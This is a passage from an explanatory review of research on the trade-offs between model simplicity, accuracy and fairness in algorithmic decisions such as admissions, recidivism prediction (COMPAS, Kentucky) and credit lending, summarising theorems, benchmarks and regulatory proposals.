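A smaller set of models can't reduce the first part of the error, because every model in it was also in the larger set. It can reduce the second part, because it offers fewer ways to fit accidental patterns. So an interpretability requirement can lower accuracy, raise it or leave it about the same. With enough data the second part almost disappears, so the requirement can still lower accuracy but can hardly raise it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model is the extreme case of this. Dziugaite and colleagues study only overall accuracy, so their analysis doesn't show which group gains or loses when data are scarce.

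They also point out that requiring a simple rule can make a good one harder to compute, for reasons unrelated to data. Consider rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always find a good rule of this form, even when one exists, but a computer can efficiently find a much longer rule that predicts just as well.

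The mathematical case also assumes that the college measures the right thing, but a real college's label may be biased. *Disciplining deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) gives the example of using medical spending as a proxy for medical need, when spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients. A more complex model might predict spending better without predicting need any better.

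### Other ways to measure fairness

Equity in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sense counts places, whoever fills them. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) starts from prediction errors instead, and in one respect it strengthens their side. It concerns calibrated models, for which a score of 0.7 means that 70% of the people with that score have the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total unfairness across the measures it studies is

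(difference in group make-up between people with and without the outcome) × (mean squared error).

The first term depends only on the population, so a more accurate model produces less total unfairness. Adjusting a model without changing its accuracy only exchanges one kind of unfairness for another. If simplifying a model makes it less accurate, total unfairness goes up.

Lower total unfairness can still be bad for the disadvantaged group. In the two-feature example, the one-feature rule has a mean squared error of 0.096. If the college splits the rule by group, the error falls to 0.080 and total unfairness falls by about 17%, but the split rule gives D none of the first 4,500 places.

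Mathematical conflicts between fairness measures can look worse than they are in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a study of 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small disparities instead of requiring none. They found many models that came close to satisfying several measures at once, even though no model could satisfy all of them exactly.

### Rudin's case for simple models

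In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences. Rudin argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally when such data is well prepared. Rudin allows that some applications might need a model nobody can understand, but had not come across one in work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

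Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm that searches for short lists of rules produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for only three kinds of people:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

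Rudin reports that this model is as accurate as COMPAS. The model ignores race and gives very different people the same prediction, so if the theorem's assumptions held, some other rule would be both more accurate and more equitable. But the existence of a better rule would not justify using COMPAS, which is more complex than this model and, on Rudin's evidence, no more accurate.

Complexity can also introduce recording errors, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave out by assuming that their college records every feature correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. Two people with identical histories could then get different bail decisions.

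Rudin also disputes the usual way of measuring the trade-off, which is to run several algorithms once on a fixed dataset. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Understanding the models helped the team find mistakes in the data and correct false assumptions about the data, which improved the predictions much more. The most accurate models the team ended up with were simple. A college that could see how its model worked might notice that the model was missing a useful feature. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's mathematical model assumes that there are no such problems to find.

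Some of the models Rudin defends also fall outside their definition of simplicity. A scorecard that adds up points can give almost every applicant a different score, so it doesn't have to group applicants together. Its score also doesn't have to equal the average quality of the people who receive it, which their proofs require.

### When many models predict about equally well

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a mathematical reason to expect simple models to do well. They consider all the models whose error on the training data is within a small margin *θ* of the best:

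error(*f*) ≤ error(best model) + *θ*.

The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one. It is named after the 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. If the set is large, it probably contains a simple model. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 possible models are in the set. A random selection of 526 models then has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them.

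Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that interpretable models are not a random selection, so they prove a second result. It assumes that every near-equal complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change in a model causes only a small change in its error. The result depends heavily on the first assumption, which a practitioner may not be able to check. They suggest comparing several very different methods instead. If these perform about equally well, the set of near-equal models is probably large and searching for a simple one is worthwhile.

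*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why this may be common with data about people. Whether someone commits another crime may depend on whether they find a job, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction. Chance events like this make complex models more likely to fit coincidences in the training data. An analyst who checks the models on new data will notice this and switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction perform almost as well as the best one. This explains why a simple model may be the best one an analyst can learn, but it doesn't show that the people the model groups together are really alike.

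A set of models with nearly equal accuracy can also contain fairer ones. If two models each misclassify 10% of people, they can disagree on as many as 20%, so their selection rates can differ substantially. But the set may not contain a single model that is both simple and fair.

In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) looked for the largest and smallest disparities possible among models with nearly equal accuracy. They used scorecards and decision diagrams, which are like decision trees whose branches can rejoin. With a 10% allowance, a model's error could exceed the best model's by up to a tenth of the gap between the best model's error and the error from always predicting the more common outcome. These are their average results for predicting which credit card clients in Taiwan would default, given as men's predicted default rate minus women's,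 in percentage points.

| Model | 1% allowance | 10% allowance | 20% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard, up to 15 weights | −16.0 to 5.9 | −21.5 to 12.0 | −23.6 to 13.7 |
| Scorecard, up to 9 weights | no such model | −12.4 to −0.9 | −17.6 to 5.3 |
| Diagram, up to 7 questions | −27.9 to 19.3 | −31.0 to 22.9 | −33.0 to 24.4 |
| Diagram, up to 4 questions | −27.2 to 18.1 | −29.2 to 20.2 | −31.2 to 21.5 |

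Limiting a scorecard to nine weights removed many of the options, including some of the most unequal ones. With a 10% allowance, every remaining scorecard predicted more defaults among women on average, but Langlade and colleagues overstate this result when they call the disparity inevitable. The −0.9 figure is an average over five random samples with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, so at least one sample must have had a scorecard that predicted more defaults among men.

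Their results on data about Florida criminal defendants are clearer. With five weights and a 20% allowance, every scorecard predicted reoffending more often for African-Americans than for everyone else, by at least 18.7 points on average. On US census data, all scorecards with fewer than 20 weights predicted high incomes more often for men. But some of them were better at identifying high-income women than high-income men, so by that measure the size limit did not have to disadvantage women.

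The decision diagrams lost much less flexibility. But each of their questions can combine many features, so a diagram with four questions may still be hard to read. Langlade and colleagues trained every model on only 500 people and measured these disparities on the same people. Different models are more likely to fit equally well when the sample is small, so the ranges might be narrower with more data.

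This is all consistent with the improvability theorem, because a simple model can be nearly as accurate as the best one and still be strictly improvable. Near-equal accuracy limits only the overall loss, which can be small even when the loss for a small group is large. In the two-feature example, a model that recognised every strong A applicant and rejected every strong D applicant would be correct for 99% of people. Anyone who defends a simple model by citing near-equal accuracy therefore needs to check its errors separately for each group.

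### From models to decisions

Fazelpour argues that a mathematical trade-off between two properties of a model doesn't establish a conflict between the values those properties are meant to serve. The argument is about the trade-offs that accuracy is said to have with fairness and with interpretability, but it applies equally to a trade-off between simplicity and equity. One problem is that the formal measures may not capture what people want, as with medical spending. In another example, from a study Fazelpour cites, people lost trust in a model's predictions after learning that they came from a simple decision tree.

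A second problem is that people often make the final decision. Fazelpour illustrates this with invented error scores (lower is better) for two equally common types of case.

| | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Algorithm 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Person | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

If each case goes to whichever of them handles that type better, the person and Algorithm 1 together average 0.475. The person and Algorithm 2 do better, averaging 0.45, although Algorithm 2 is less accurate by itself. An interpretable model might have a similar advantage if it helps experts see when they know better. That advantage requires people to divide the cases well, but Fazelpour notes that some kinds of explanation have made experts more likely to accept wrong predictions.

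A model of one round of admissions also leaves out the later effects of decisions. A lender could equalise approval rates by lending to more people from a disadvantaged group who are unlikely to repay. Their defaults would damage their credit scores and could make it harder for them to borrow later. Those loans would still increase equity as Kleinberg and Mullainathan measure it.

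## Benchmark comparisons of simple and complex models

The proofs don't show how much worse a simple model performs on real data, or for which people. To find out, researchers train simple and complex models on some cases with known outcomes and compare them on the rest. Few of these experiments measure fairness as well as accuracy, and the best-known ones date from 2018 to 2023.

### Small trees at a fixed disparity

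Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, asked how much accuracy an institution loses by using a very small decision tree instead of a complex model with the same disparity. To compare models of different types, they defined "decision complexity" as the smallest number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction about a new person. This is the number of questions and endpoints in a tree, or the number of features in logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. A nearest-neighbour model compares each new person with everyone in the training data, so its complexity is the number of people in that data.

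The comparisons used three public datasets. COMPAS records whether 6,172 Florida defendants reoffended within two years. Adult records whether 30,162 people in 1994 US census data earned over $50,000. German records whether 1,000 people had good or bad credit. The groups were defined by race in COMPAS, sex in Adult, and age in German (25 and under against over 25).

| Model | COMPAS | Adult | German |
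|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, up to two questions per person | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Tree, up to three questions per person | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Small neural network | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| Tree grown by standard software | 779 | 5,101 | 329 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4,629 | 22,621 | 750 |
| Random forest (100 trees) | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 |

The measure is rough. By this measure, the neural network is simpler than the standard tree on COMPAS, although a person can follow a tree one question at a time. Jo and colleagues therefore also used their own judgement to grade how easily someone could work through each model in their head.

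Their method searches for the tree that makes the most correct predictions while keeping the disparity under a cap. For selection rates, the constraint is

|selection rate in one group − selection rate in another| ≤ *δ*,

for every pair of groups. They tried values of *δ* from 0.01 to 0.55, and ran other versions that capped differences in error rates. For the complex models they used existing fairness methods, which alter the data before training, the training itself, or the predictions afterwards.

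At the same disparity, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the small tree on people outside the training data. A random forest beat a two-question tree by about 6 points on the German dataset, and a neural network beat one by about 3 points on COMPAS. These results fit Agarwal's theorem that some more complex model is better on both accuracy and fairness.

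The 4.2-point average covers only the disparities that both kinds of model reached. On COMPAS, the two-question trees reached disparities below 0.15 and the neural network did not. On all three datasets, the small trees regularly came close to full parity, while no other method consistently got below 0.05. Jo and colleagues think this is probably because their method sets a limit on disparity, whereas the others only try to reduce it. If so, the advantage comes from that limit and has little to do with the trees being small.

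A useless model can also easily achieve near-parity. Slightly under half of the COMPAS defendants reoffended, so predicting that nobody will reoffend produces no disparity and is right a little over half the time. The small trees' accuracy on COMPAS ranged from 55% to 68%, and a tree at the bottom of that range is barely more accurate than predicting the same thing for everyone.

The 4.2 points could be too high or too low. One of the rival methods is designed to equalise rates between groups, yet its disparities were around 0.6 to 0.9, which suggests that the complex models may not have had the best available help in reducing them. But the small trees were also at a disadvantage. The search often ran out of time before finding the best three-question tree, and on Adult the trees were trained on data from 2,700 people, while the other models had more than 22,000. In a like-for-like comparison,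 these trees were more accurate at any given disparity than trees from an older method that takes shortcuts, so using badly built trees can make the loss of accuracy from simplicity look larger than it is.

### Adding variables can widen a disparity

Jabbari and colleagues (2020) varied the number of features a model could use instead of the type of model. Ferry and colleagues report that the experiment measured statistical parity and equal opportunity on synthetic and real data and found no general trade-off between simplicity and fairness. The results depended on how closely group membership, the other features and the label were correlated. Letting the model use group membership made it much less fair when membership was even moderately correlated with the label. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's splitting theorem describes the same danger. Ferry and colleagues add that a different measure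 of interpretability might have given different results.

A variable can widen gaps between groups even if it doesn't record group membership. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, studied a recidivism tool using pretrial cases from Broward County, Florida, between 2013 and 2016. Adding data on defendants' neighbourhoods barely improved the tool's predictions, but it substantially widened the gaps between races and between richer and poorer defendants. This was true of both risk scores and false positive rates (the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had flagged).

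Dropping the neighbourhood would therefore make the tool simpler and reduce the disparity with almost no loss of accuracy. This is consistent with the improvability theorem, which guarantees only that some more detailed rule is better. Unlike an applicant's essay, a neighbourhood may provide little information about an individual beyond which group they probably belong to.

### Are the simple models easier to understand?

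In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested whether accurate models are harder to understand. They used 1,044 records of Portuguese students to predict who would fail and might need tutoring, and 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, to predict which homes would sell for at least $645,000. They assumed that schools could tutor only a quarter of students and that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of houses, so they measured both overall accuracy and precision in the top quarter, which is how often the model was right about the quarter of cases it ranked highest.

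| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: top-quarter precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: top-quarter precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The best complex and simple models had almost the same overall accuracy, but on the housing data, boosted trees were 7 points more precise in the top quarter than the best simple model. A college with few places also cares mostly about the top of its ranking, so it may not be reassured by similar overall accuracy.

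Bell and colleagues then recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each person saw one simple model and one complex model. For each model, they predicted the output for a new case and named the most important feature. People did about equally well with both kinds on average, but they found the simple models more confusing. When shown a decision tree, many assumed that the question at the top was the most important, whether or not it was.

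Bell and colleagues concluded that there was no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, meaning how well people can predict and understand a model's output. But every participant also saw a summary of which features mattered most to the model. The summary may have been enough to answer the study's questions, but it wouldn't necessarily help someone find a mistake or a hidden proxy. The study also provides little evidence about fairness. The researchers found that accuracy varied with students' sex and their parents' education, but did not investigate whether these gaps were larger for simple or complex models.

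### Predicting who will reoffend

Much of the argument about simple models and fairness concerns the COMPAS tool. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be misclassified as being at higher risk of violent reoffending. Among defendants who went on to reoffend violently, white defendants were 63% more likely than Black defendants to have been wrongly labelled low risk.

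In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested whether COMPAS predicted better than much simpler methods. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, their logistic regression with seven variables was 66.6% accurate, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. They then cut the model to two variables, which Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) lists as age and number of prior convictions. This model nearly matched COMPAS in accuracy and bias. Volunteers who read short descriptions of the defendants, without being told their race, made errors with the same racial pattern.

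equivant, the maker of COMPAS, disputed the comparison in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, objecting that the two-variable model had no outside validation and had probably overfitted its data. That seems unlikely to matter much, because a model with two variables can't closely fit chance patterns among thousands of defendants. Lin, Jung and colleagues also got similar results on the same county's data in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), with 65% accuracy for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression with five risk factors.

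The company's other, more important objection is that the risk score uses only six inputs, and that most of the 137 items people cite belong to a separate assessment of defendants' needs. Outsiders can't check this because the full model is secret. If this is true, COMPAS is hard to understand mainly because the company won't publish it. Dressel and Farid would also have compared two fairly simple models, so we could learn little from their result about what a complex model can do. The result would still show that cutting a model to two variables need not increase its racial disparity.

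*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports a better test, which Rudin also worked on. The researchers used 1,954 records from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky to predict six kinds of reoffending over six months and two years. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen person who reoffends a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

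No type of complex model consistently did best in Florida, while boosted trees did slightly better than the other models on every task in Kentucky. The best interpretable models had AUCs within 0.026 of the best complex ones in Florida and within 0.015 in Kentucky. The Kentucky dataset was larger, so the boosted trees' lead there fits Dziugaite and colleagues' argument that complex models gain more from large datasets.

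The explainable boosting machine was one of the best interpretable models. Separate charts show how much each feature, and each of a few pairs of features, adds to the score. The model is interpretable by design, and people can inspect it. But it is not simple, because it uses many features and can give different scores to people who differ only slightly.

Wang and colleagues also trained a much shorter scorecard, which predicts any new conviction within two years in Kentucky using only the number of prior arrests. It gives one point for at least two arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five. The predicted probability is 1 / (1 + e^(2 − points)).

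| Prior arrests | Points | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 27% |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 or more | 3 | 73% |

A 19-year-old with three recent arrests gets the same prediction as a 60-year-old whose three arrests were decades ago. The next table gives AUC within each group for the two models and for the Arnold PSA, a public scorecard used in Kentucky.

| Group | Explainable boosting machine | Three-point scorecard | Arnold PSA |
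|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.742 | 0.705 | 0.692 |
| White | 0.751 | 0.708 | 0.713 |
| Other races | 0.696 | 0.620 | 0.653 |
| Women | 0.745 | 0.699 | 0.714 |
| Men | 0.753 | 0.712 | 0.709 |

Replacing the boosting machine with the scorecard lowers performance by about 4 points for Black and white defendants and by nearly 8 for people of other races. So most of the loss in Kentucky came from making the model very short, and hardly any from making it possible to inspect. People of other races are the smallest group, at about 2.5% of the data, but that is still some 6,000 records, so their extra loss is probably not chance.

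One of Wang and colleagues' two fairness measures is based only on how similar AUC is across groups. By that measure, the scorecard is fairer between Black and white defendants than the boosting machine, because the AUC gap is 0.3 points instead of 0.9. But the scorecard's AUC is lower than the boosting machine's for both groups, and the gap is smaller only because the drop is slightly larger for white defendants.

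Their other measure is whether people with the same score are convicted at the same rate in every group. A simple rule that ignores group would fail this test under Kleinberg and Mullainathan's disadvantage condition, but the scorecard roughly passed it for Black and white defendants. A court that learned a defendant's race would have had little reason to adjust the score, so the incentive in the splitting theorem was weak here. All the models failed the test by overstating risk for people of other races, who were convicted less often than everyone else with the same score.

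Wang and colleagues present evidence that interpretable models can match complex ones in accuracy. They conclude that the same is true of fairness, but their evidence doesn't support this because they never measured the fairness of the complex models they trained.

Wang and colleagues also explain that they didn't try to correct their models for fairness because many corrections make a model harder to interpret. One method in Jo and colleagues' experiment, for example, removes the part of each feature that is correlated with race. Two people with three prior arrests each could then have different values for that feature, and neither value would be three. Other methods adjust the predictions afterwards, so the points on a scorecard no longer add up to the score that the court sees. Wang and colleagues thought it more promising to build fairness into training, but said this would need new algorithms.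 Jo and colleagues' capped trees are one such algorithm, though they give a yes or no instead of a risk score.

More recent work studies models in which a simple part decides some cases and a complex part decides the rest. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) measures how often each group gets its decision from the simple part. The rates differed widely between groups in nearly all experiments, and in several cases almost everyone in one group got an interpretable decision while almost nobody in another did. With one method on COMPAS data, Black defendants generally got interpretable decisions less often than other groups. This makes it harder for them to check or contest a decision, but doesn't establish that the decisions were worse. If Kleinberg and Mullainathan are right, the complex part's decisions about them might even be more accurate.

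*Bias and fairness evaluation of predictive models of recidivism* (2026), a small study in a high-school research journal, found that boosted trees were the most accurate but that logistic regression's error rates varied less across groups. Black defendants had higher false positive rates than white defendants in every model. The study is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that complexity alone reduces disparities. Langlade and colleagues' 2025 work on models that perform about equally well suggests that results vary so much because a more complex type of model can allow both fairer and less fair versions.

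### What the datasets leave out

Jo and colleagues' COMPAS data had only six features, so every model was limited to what somebody had already chosen to record and keep. In the college example, this is like comparing a simple and a complex way of ranking applicants after throwing away all the essays. Bell and colleagues removed postcodes from their housing data, partly because postcodes are linked with race, although they had been the strongest predictors in early versions. That may have been the right decision, but it means their comparison can't show what a complex model would have done with postcodes.

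To test the value of extra information, Lin and colleagues used data from another risk tool to add ten risk factors, including education, employment and substance use, to the original five. Their logistic regression became better at ranking people by risk, but its accuracy barely changed. Few people in those data had more than a 50% chance of reoffending, so the best yes-or-no prediction was nearly always "no", even with the extra factors. Accuracy can therefore fail to reflect the value of extra information. Tolan, Miron and colleagues (2019) found that machine learning slightly outperformed a structured assessment of young offenders in Catalonia, and that the results improved with more data or more features.

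Small samples also make differences between groups hard to measure. A quarter of the German dataset is 250 people, and a gap of several points between two groups of that size can easily be due to chance. Researchers often merge the smallest groups to get usable numbers, as both Jo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did with race. But a simple rule might treat one of the merged groups much worse than another, and these experiments wouldn't detect it.

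The labels may also be biased. In the Florida data, reoffending means a new charge, which depends partly on whom the police arrest. If they arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, a model that predicts arrests well will overstate that group's risk and still score as accurate on the benchmark. In Kentucky, Wang and colleagues counted only charges that led to convictions, which may reduce the problem, but they couldn't do this for new charges in Florida.

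Results from one place may not hold in another. Wang and colleagues found that when predicting general reoffending over two years in Kentucky, complex models trained in Florida had AUCs 5.1 to 8.6 points lower than those trained in Kentucky. For interpretable models, the drop was 4.6 to 12.0 points. These drops are much larger than the gap between the best simple and complex models within either place, though part of them may come from different definitions of reoffending.

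Benchmarks may therefore understate how much complex models can add, especially for people whom the few recorded variables describe poorly. They may also understate the harm, since Jabri's neighbourhood data widened disparities while adding almost nothing to accuracy. Credit-bureau files allow a stronger test because they cover far more people in far more detail.

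## Studies of lending models on credit data

A lender can score people on hundreds of entries from their credit files, more than any regulator could follow. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask whether the regulator should require a simpler model or allow the complex one under conditions. From a mathematical model and a test on real credit card accounts, they conclude that the lender and the regulator usually both do better with the complex model if the regulator constrains it in the right way. In the test, though, the unconstrained complex model had a much larger approval gap than a simple one.

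### A regulator who sees only part of the model

The lender in their mathematical model cares only about accuracy. Let *y* be 1 for a borrower who repays and 0 for one who defaults, and let *f*(*x*) be the predicted chance that someone with credit file *x* repays. The lender chooses *f* to minimise the mean squared error, which is the average of (*y* − *f*(*x*))². The regulator wants accuracy too, but it also dislikes a gap between groups, so it would like to minimise

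mean squared error + *λ* × (average majority score − average minority score).

The number *λ* says how much accuracy the regulator would give up to narrow the gap.

The regulator can't take in the whole of *f*. It sees a short description, which is the weighted sum of a few variables that comes closest to reproducing the lender's scores. If the description uses missed payments and card limits, it shows roughly how far the score falls with each missed payment and rises with a higher limit. The regulator can demand a model whose description has particular weights. The lender then complies with those weights and arranges everything the description leaves out to suit itself. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess compare three policies:

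- **Simple model:** the lender may use only a weighted sum of a few variables, so the regulator sees and controls everything.
- **General explanation:** the lender may use any model, and the regulator sets the weights in a description of the model's average behaviour, using the variables that best predict repayment.
- **Targeted explanation:** the lender may use any model, and the regulator sets the weights in a description that uses the variables that best predict which group a person belongs to.

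The regulator's ideal model raises the scores of people whose credit files look like those of minority borrowers and lowers other people's scores. The lender's model therefore differs from it mostly in how it treats variables linked to group membership, and a targeted explanation covers exactly those variables. In this framework, a targeted explanation is always at least as good for the regulator as a general one. Neither kind of explanation requires the lender's score to use anyone's race.

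### When a simple model is the better choice

Let *f*\* be the regulator's ideal model. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess prove that a complex model with a constrained explanation is better for the regulator than a simple model whenever

(error in describing *f* − *f*\* with the explanation's variables) < (error in reproducing *f*\* with the simple model's variables).

Both errors are mean squared errors. A simple model does better if a few variables can't describe how the lender and the regulator disagree, or if a few variables can almost reproduce the ideal model.

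The condition is easier to read when both policies use the same variables. The two resulting models then differ only in the part that the explanation leaves out, and the complex model is better if

(squared error that this part removes) > *λ* × (gap in average scores that this part adds).

If the hidden part of the lender's model widens the gap at all, a regulator that cares enough about the gap will prefer a simple model. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess consider this case unusual. They argue that requiring simplicity hurts both the lender and the regulator unless the disagreement between them is about as large and complicated as the ideal model.

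Sometimes a regulator doesn't need to constrain the model. Suppose a hospital buys a screening tool from a vendor that cares about a different mix of patients, but both want the right prediction for every kind of patient. With enough data, a flexible model can give each kind its own prediction, so the vendor's best model is also the hospital's. If the tool can use only a few variables, its predictions have to trade off accuracy between different kinds of patient, and the vendor and hospital will want different trade-offs.

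The argument generously assumes that the regulator knows the data well enough to calculate the weights it wants, and that the lender uses the hidden part of its model only to improve accuracy. A lender that wanted to turn away minority applicants could use the hidden part for that instead.

In the later paper *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) sort rules by whether they apply before training, between training and use, or after a model is in use. They treat the timing of compliance checks as a separate choice. A ban on complex models applies before training, while the two explanation policies apply between training and use.

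### The test on credit card accounts

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested the policies on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models on 80% of the files and measured results on the rest. The files contained 518 variables for predicting whether each person would default within two years. About a fifth of the people belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, which the researchers inferred from names and addresses. The complex models were boosted trees. The simple models and the explanations each used five variables.

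The table shows the results if the lender approves everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. Gaps are the majority's figure minus the minority's, in percentage points.

| Model | Approval gap | Gap in average score | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.103 |
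| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |

The targeted explanation nearly eliminated the approval gap, and the resulting model still predicted better than either simple model. The paper's introduction understates the simple model's effect by saying it reduces the gap "by only 1.0 percentage points". In the results, the gap falls by 3.5 points, to 1.0. The regulator's simple model also had a slightly smaller gap in average scores than the complex model with the targeted explanation, which could matter if a lender also uses scores to set interest rates.

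The general explanation relied mostly on past repayment problems, such as the share of accounts on which a person had ever fallen behind. The targeted explanation also used information about how much credit people had and how they used it, including their average card limit. In the lender's own model, a higher limit went with a lower predicted risk of default. Under the targeted constraint, it went with a slightly higher predicted risk.

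The lender chose its simple model purely for accuracy, so comparing it with the unconstrained complex model shows the effect of complexity alone. The complex model was more accurate, but its approval gap was 4.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the simple model. Adding the fairness constraint to the complex model removed almost the whole gap and a little over half of its accuracy gain over the simple model. Both results are consistent with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem.

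The simple models were also very weak. Always predicting the average repayment rate would give an error of about 0.130. The lender's simple model reduced that error by only 15%, compared with 28% for the unconstrained boosted trees and 26% for a plain weighted sum of all 518 variables. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from the limit of five variables rather than from giving up boosted trees. A commercial credit score, which itself summarizes many entries in a credit file, had an error of 0.103 when used alone. This beat both simple models and equalled the complex model with the targeted explanation. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess repeated the comparison with ten and twenty variables and reported the same pattern.

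The main sample included only people who had already obtained a card from some lender, so the approval gaps among all applicants could be quite different.

The researchers also tested the policies for a regulator concerned with defaults in a recession instead of gaps between groups. Complex models with constrained explanations again did better than simple ones, but the regulator's choice of explanation made little difference. Both explanations drew mainly on past credit problems, which also help predict who would default in a downturn.

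### Four credit card models

FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that studies financial technology, ran a related study with Blattner and Spiess. The main report is Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded the project, and seven companies that sell tools for explaining or adjusting models took part. Several of these organisations could benefit from evidence that lenders can use complex models responsibly. However, the study also produced unfavourable results, as some tools did no better than picking variables at random.

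The researchers trained four models on credit-bureau data about people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. Two were relatively simple and used 44 variables that an automatic method had selected from 652. The other two used all 652. The researchers compared Black and Hispanic applicants (the minority group) with non-Hispanic white applicants (the majority group), with race again inferred from names and addresses. Their main measure of disparity is the adverse impact ratio, the minority approval rate divided by the majority approval rate. The ratio is 1 when the rates are equal, and many lenders aim for at least 0.8.

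| Model | Variables | AUC | Adverse impact ratio | Gap in average predicted default | Gap in wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 | 0.66 | 10 points | 19 points |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 | 0.68 | 9 points | 19 points |
| Boosted trees | 652 | 0.871 | 0.73 | 12 points | 16 points |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 | 0.81 | 10 points | 11 points |

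AUC here measures how well the model ranks people by their risk of default. Wrong rejections are rejections of people who would have repaid.

Both complex models predicted better, had higher adverse impact ratios and had smaller gaps in wrong rejections. Blattner, Stark and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A model with few variables gives each one more weight, including any closely linked to race. It may also apply one broad trend to everyone and so exaggerate differences between groups. But they overstate the results by reporting smaller disparities for the complex models on every measure, because the boosted trees had the largest gap in average predicted default.

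The adverse impact ratios also depend on each model's approval cutoff. The researchers set the cutoffs so that the applicants each model approved had a predicted default rate of 5%. This let the boosted trees approve anyone with a predicted risk of up to 20%, while the limit for the logistic regression was 15%, and a more lenient cutoff generally raises the ratio. With a cutoff of 20% for both, the logistic regression approved 58% of minority applicants and 78% of majority applicants, and the boosted trees approved 56% and 78%. The boosted trees' advantage on this measure therefore seems to come from approving more people at the same predicted default rate. This would benefit applicants only if lenders used the extra accuracy to approve more of them.

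The models also hadn't been reviewed for fairness or refined over several versions, as lenders' models normally are before use. Blattner, Stark and colleagues acknowledge that the industry's experience may not match their finding that simple models performed poorly, since lenders have spent decades choosing the variables in their own. One fairly simple model built by a participating company was about as accurate and fair as some of the complex ones.

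### Dropping suspect variables or searching for a fairer model

A less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. American fair-lending law can require a lender to adopt one. Lenders have traditionally looked for one by finding the variables that contribute most to a disparity and dropping or modifying them. This method depends on seeing what drives the model, so it tests whether understanding a model helps people make it fairer.

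The participating companies proposed fairer versions of the logistic regression and the boosted trees. Two proposals dropped the variables most closely tied to the disparity. A third gave some people's records more weight in training, which had almost no effect. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in a shorter workshop paper with the same title, describe three automated alternatives:

- One rewards a model during training for being accurate and penalises it for the gap in average scores. Changing the size of the penalty produces a range of models to choose from.
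- Another combines this with a second model, which looks for disparities in the first one's predictions and feeds the results back into training.
- The last tries many combinations of variables and settings without using anyone's race. A separate team can then check the resulting models for accuracy and disparities.

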